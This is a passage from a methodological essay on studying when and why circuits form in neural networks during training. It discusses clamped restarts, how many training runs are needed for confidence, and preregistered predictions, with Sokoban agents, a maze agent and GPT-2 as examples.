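Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden improvement probably comes from the interaction of three parts that are each learned gradually. But when the team took checkpoints from a normal run and made the matching perfect in each one, copying still seemed to appear suddenly. In that run, better copying would have helped the network little until the matching began to work. Even an intervention repeated at every checkpoint can therefore miss how a part would have developed on its own.

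When the network had only one second-layer head throughout training, it still learned the task, whichever head was kept, but later than with all eight. The extra heads weren't necessary, but they sped up learning. Similarly, if a later structure still forms when its supposed cause is removed, that cause may still make it form sooner when present.

### Restart an agent

These clamping experiments used a fixed dataset. In an agent, holding a part fixed also changes the training data. Without its winner-takes-all kernels, a Sokoban agent would probably solve fewer levels and practise on different positions. If another circuit then formed late, the cause could be the missing kernels or the different practice.

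A second restart can separate these causes by training the altered agent on games played by a normal one. V-trace, which Taufeeque and colleagues used to train their agent, corrects for experience collected by a slightly different policy. The correction becomes less reliable as the two policies become more different, so this test works best for short restarts.

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) changes the reward of a model trained by reinforcement learning and leaves its parts alone. The model had begun to answer questions about videos using a shortcut that relied less on the picture. The study restarted training from three points, each time adding the same penalty for the shortcut and training for the same number of steps.

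| Restart point | Shortcut score with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Before the shortcut appeared | Fell to 0.60 |
| As it appeared | Fell to about 0.74–0.78 |
| After it was established | Stayed at about 0.78–0.88 |

The penalty worked best before the shortcut was established. A model without an established shortcut also has less to unlearn, so the final scores alone don't show how much harder the shortcut had become to change. To connect the result to a circuit, a researcher would have to find the part of the model that produces the shortcut and hold it fixed in the same three restarts.

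Changing the data can also provide causal evidence, as when the mouse trained without about twenty of its starting positions. In ordinary language-model training, *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) takes 1.2 billion tokens chosen to help a circuit form and moves them to the start of the run, leaving the overall set of training data unchanged. The model still had an advantage on held-out text after 100 billion tokens, so the order of the data had a lasting effect.

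### How many runs are enough?

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and plan extension kernels in their original Sokoban network and four others. If a share p of all such runs would develop this structure, the chance of seeing it in all five is p⁵, which is 5% when p is 0.55. We can therefore conclude, with 95% one-sided confidence, only that at least 55% of runs would develop it.

| Runs, all successful | Smallest share of runs supported at 95% confidence |
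|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The evidence for winner-takes-all is weaker, because only "most" of the networks showed a clear pattern. If that means four out of five, the lower limit on the share of networks that show it is 34%. The team measured when the structure formed in only one run, at 10 to 19 million steps, so we don't know how much the timing varies between runs.

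It takes more runs to establish when a circuit forms than to establish that it forms. If all runs come from the same process, the chance that the next formation date falls between the earliest and latest so far is (n − 1)/(n + 1) after n runs. That is 67% after five runs, and it takes 19 runs to reach 90%. Establishing which of two circuits forms first takes fewer runs than dating them. If the two were equally likely to form first, the chance that a particular one would do so in all five runs is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

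More test levels can't replace more training runs. Bush and colleagues steered their agent in two sets of 200 levels, but each set consists of 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. Their margins of error come from repeating the test with five probes. The additional levels and probes make the result more precise for this one agent, but they don't show how another agent would behave.

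### How much do runs differ?

The mouse provides some of the best evidence on this. Elliott and colleagues trained it under twelve combinations of cheese placement and discount factor, with 14 or 15 seeds for each. The mouse always began moving up and left early in training. Their formula predicted the start of the corner stage to within about 9%. If that margin holds for every run, the start of the stage differed by at most about 20% between two runs with the same settings.

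It was harder to predict whether a run would go through the corner stage at all. With the cheese in the corner 30% of the time and a discount factor of 0.98, only some runs skipped it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the cheese in the corner 30% or 40% of the time, every run skipped it. An average date for the stage would leave out the runs that skipped it, so researchers should also report how many there were.

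Finished networks also differ in detail. In each of the five Sokoban networks, Taufeeque and colleagues' program found 21 to 31 box-movement channels and two to five long-term channels. The AlphaZero runs learned many concepts at similar times but settled on different openings. The broad structure is more repeatable than the details in these examples, but they cover only a few designs and tasks, so they don't show how much variation to expect in another agent.

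Averaging the runs can hide how fast a change was. Suppose a circuit appears instantly in each of five runs, at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 million steps. The average curve rises in five small jumps over 8 million steps, so the change looks gradual. Plotting each run separately avoids this.

### Predict a run before training it

Researchers who know how a run ended can usually find some measure that seems to predict the outcome. Predicting the outcome of a run they haven't seen is a much harder test, especially when the training conditions have changed.

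Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers could use short clamped runs to predict how new data would affect a long normal run, because each part of the circuit learns quickly when the others are clamped. In their experiments, adding image classes slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the whole circuit. They haven't shown that such predictions work for a large model or an agent.

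The formula for the mouse also makes testable predictions. If u is the share of episodes in which the cheese can be anywhere, and γ is the discount factor, the corner stage should begin after about

688u + 15.1/(1 − γ) − 180 updates

Elliott and colleagues fitted the formula's three numbers to the runs they had and don't report testing it on other runs. The formula also predicts that the corner stage will begin at about 1,740 and 1,810 updates in the two settings where no run entered it. It can therefore predict when the stage will begin only if there is another way to predict that the stage will occur.

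A good test would use settings where a simpler rule gives a clearly different prediction. With u = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.985, the formula predicts 1,170 updates. A straight line between its values for 0.98 and 0.99 gives about 1,300, which is hard to tell apart from 1,170 when individual runs can be off by 9%. At 0.995, the formula predicts about 3,180 updates, while extending the straight line gives about 2,050. A researcher would also have to predict how many runs will skip the stage, since skipping becomes more common as the discount factor rises.

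It helps to fix the prediction so that nobody can adjust it later. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026), a study of controllers for simulated neurons, froze its protocol and recorded digital fingerprints of the code and every weight file before generating the test cases. It planned each set of tests as a single campaign and allowed no reruns prompted by the results. A checkpoint study could fix its circuit measure, threshold and predicted date in the same way.

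### Are circuit explanations complete, or the only ones possible?

All these tests depend on the explanation of the finished network, and that explanation may be incomplete, as the Sokoban account certainly is. Taufeeque and colleagues show clear plan extension kernels when they average many kernels, but most of the individual box-down kernels they display don't match the idealised pattern. They describe most of the exceptions as shifted versions of the pattern or versions with an extra square or two.

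A well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 shows how much the choice of test matters. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". According to the standard explanation, some heads suppress the repeated name and later heads copy the other name. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaced these heads' activations with their activations on other sentences and checked whether the answer changed as the explanation predicts.

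In the original model, replacing the later heads' output produced the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, but replacing the earlier heads' output did so only 64.5% of the time. Changing random connections did so between 1% and 4% of the time, so the explanation is at least partly right. But testing only the later heads would have made it look almost complete.

The circuit in a checkpoint study can be incomplete if the study reports what share of the behaviour it accounts for at each checkpoint. If the share is 80% in the finished agent but only 20% at an early checkpoint, the early agent was producing most of the behaviour in another way.

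Several explanations may also fit the same network. In the toy example, changing the signs of both a and b leaves the product the same, so you can't tell from the output which version the network learned. Real networks have many more such alternatives. In Singh and colleagues' transformer, several first-layer heads fed several induction heads, so no single path was the circuit.

Having competing explanations matters less if they give the same answer to the question being asked. Bush's team described a Sokoban plan as directions in activation space, and Taufeeque's team described one as channels. A researcher could apply both descriptions to the same run. If the plan appears within the same few million steps under both, the researcher can accept that date without choosing between them. If the dates differ, the researcher should look for an intervention where the two descriptions lead to different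 predictions.

### What each kind of finding needs

| Finding | Least evidence needed | Usual error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a circuit formed | A circuit measure and an ablation on either side of the date, in several runs | Dating the moment when a score crossed a threshold | The date moves a lot with a different threshold or fresh channel labels |
| How fast it formed | Several checkpoints during the change, with unnormalised measures | Mistaking a jump in the formula for a jump in the network | The raw weights change gradually |
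| Which circuit formed first | Clearly separated dates within each run, in the same order in at least five runs | Comparing a sensitive measure with an insensitive one | The order reverses when the thresholds change |
| Why it formed | Restarts that change only the suspected cause, with a matched control | Treating two changes that happen together as cause and effect | The circuit forms on time without the supposed cause |

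### An invented claim, from start to verdict

Suppose a researcher studies one Sokoban run and reports that "plan extension appears suddenly at 6 million steps and causes competition between routes to develop." This claim contains all four kinds of finding.

The researcher trains four more agents and dates each mechanism by when its raw weights reach half their final strength:

| Run | Plan extension | Competition |
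|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 6 million | 14 million |
| 2 | 5 million | 12 million |
| 3 | 6 million | 15 million |
| 4 | 8 million | 17 million |
| 5 | 9 million | 22 million |

Ablations begin to affect the agents' plans at about the times the measures indicate, so the measures seem to track working mechanisms. But plan extension formed anywhere between 5 and 9 million steps, depending on the run, so "at 6 million" was too precise. "Suddenly" was also wrong, because dense checkpoints show the weights growing over about 3 million steps in every run. The finding that plan extension forms first holds up, since it did so in all five runs and still does when the researcher sets the threshold at 20% or 80% of final strength.

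To test the cause, the researcher restarts each run from 4 million steps under four conditions:

| Restart | Average date of competition |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 million |
| Unrelated kernels held at zero | 17 million |
| Extension kernels held at zero | 30 million |
| Extension kernels held at zero, training on a normal agent's games | 20 million |

Competition still develops without plan extension, but 13 million steps later than in the control. The delay shrinks to 3 million steps when the altered agent learns from a normal agent's games. So plan extension speeds up competition, mostly by changing the positions the agent learns from.

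The researcher suspects that the useful positions are those with two good routes for one box. If so, agents trained on levels with only one route per box should develop competition much later. Before training five such agents, the researcher predicts that competition will reach half strength by 40 million steps in at most one of them. It reaches half strength in four of them by 25 million steps.

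The prediction has failed, so the researcher should withdraw the explanation about two-route positions. The restarts still support the claim that plan extension speeds up competition. A better guess might be that competition also develops because different boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Testing that would require a new prediction and new runs.
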